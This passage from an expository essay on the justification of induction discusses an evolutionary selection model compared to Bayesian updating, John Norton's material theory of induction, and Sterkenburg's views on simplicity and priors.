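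Ebtekar and colleagues test whether evolution escapes the argument, since living things learn well although their earliest ancestors presumably knew nothing. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each of which computes a fixed function from 19 inputs to 19 values. Each day brings one input, and only the creatures that return that same number survive. On the first three days the inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If all functions are equally common at the start, the survivors agree on these three inputs and on nothing else, so only 1 in 19 survives a new input on the fourth day, as on the first. In this model, selection works just like Bayesian updating, with the initial population as the prior.

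The outcome is very different if half of the initial creatures compute the identity and the other half compute random functions. Only 1 in 6,859 of the random half survives the first three days, so more than 99.98% of the survivors compute the identity. Nearly all of the survivors then survive the fourth day. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution started with this kind of bias, because molecules form simple computing devices more readily than complicated ones. Selection then strengthened the bias, but it could not have created one from a uniform population.

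For the same reason, Ebtekar and colleagues are not satisfied with the claim that real data have low complexity. They ask what the complexity is relative to, and argue that any appeal to past success faces the same counting argument. Their theorem about information vantage points avoids this problem because it doesn't guarantee that the learner's bias matches the world.

### Local facts in place of a universal rule

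In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), the philosopher John Norton argues that inductive inferences are justified by facts about their particular subject, not by a universal rule. If one sample of bismuth melts at 271°C, a chemist can conclude that other samples do too, because pure samples of an element generally have the same melting point. An inference of the same form about wax is not justified, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

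Norton treats simplicity in the same way, as a stand-in for background facts. An astronomer who fits a comet's path with an ellipse before trying a more complicated curve relies on what physicists know about gravity, and would have no reason to try an ellipse first on a graph of share prices. In terms of bits, a learner uses the background facts to decide where to put its prior weight for one kind of problem. Those facts needn't apply to problems in general, so Norton can accept that there is no distribution D over all problems.

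Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree with Norton about the classical preference for small classes, because the theorems behind it show that small classes limit overfitting whether or not they are more likely to contain the truth. They are much closer to him on single functions, where they hold that a preference for smooth or short ones is a substantive assumption. Their suggestion to look for the structure of each domain also resembles his theory.

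The obvious objection to Norton is that his background facts are themselves general claims learned by induction. For example, the claim that samples of an element share their melting point covers samples nobody has tested. Norton accepts that this claim rests on further facts, such as facts about atoms, but denies that the chain must end in a universal rule, because facts in different areas can support one another. The theorem about past problems still applies to the whole collection of facts, since any record of past observations is consistent with every possible future. This is unsurprising on what Sterkenburg calls the Bayesian establishment view, because a prior expresses assumptions that have no absolute justification.

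Norton doesn't claim to offer such a justification. His theory describes how people who already know something can learn more, while the creatures in the evolutionary example start with no knowledge. Their success still depends on a local fact, namely that the way molecules combine produces an initial population with many creatures that compute the identity. This bias can match the world without any creature having a reason to adopt it.
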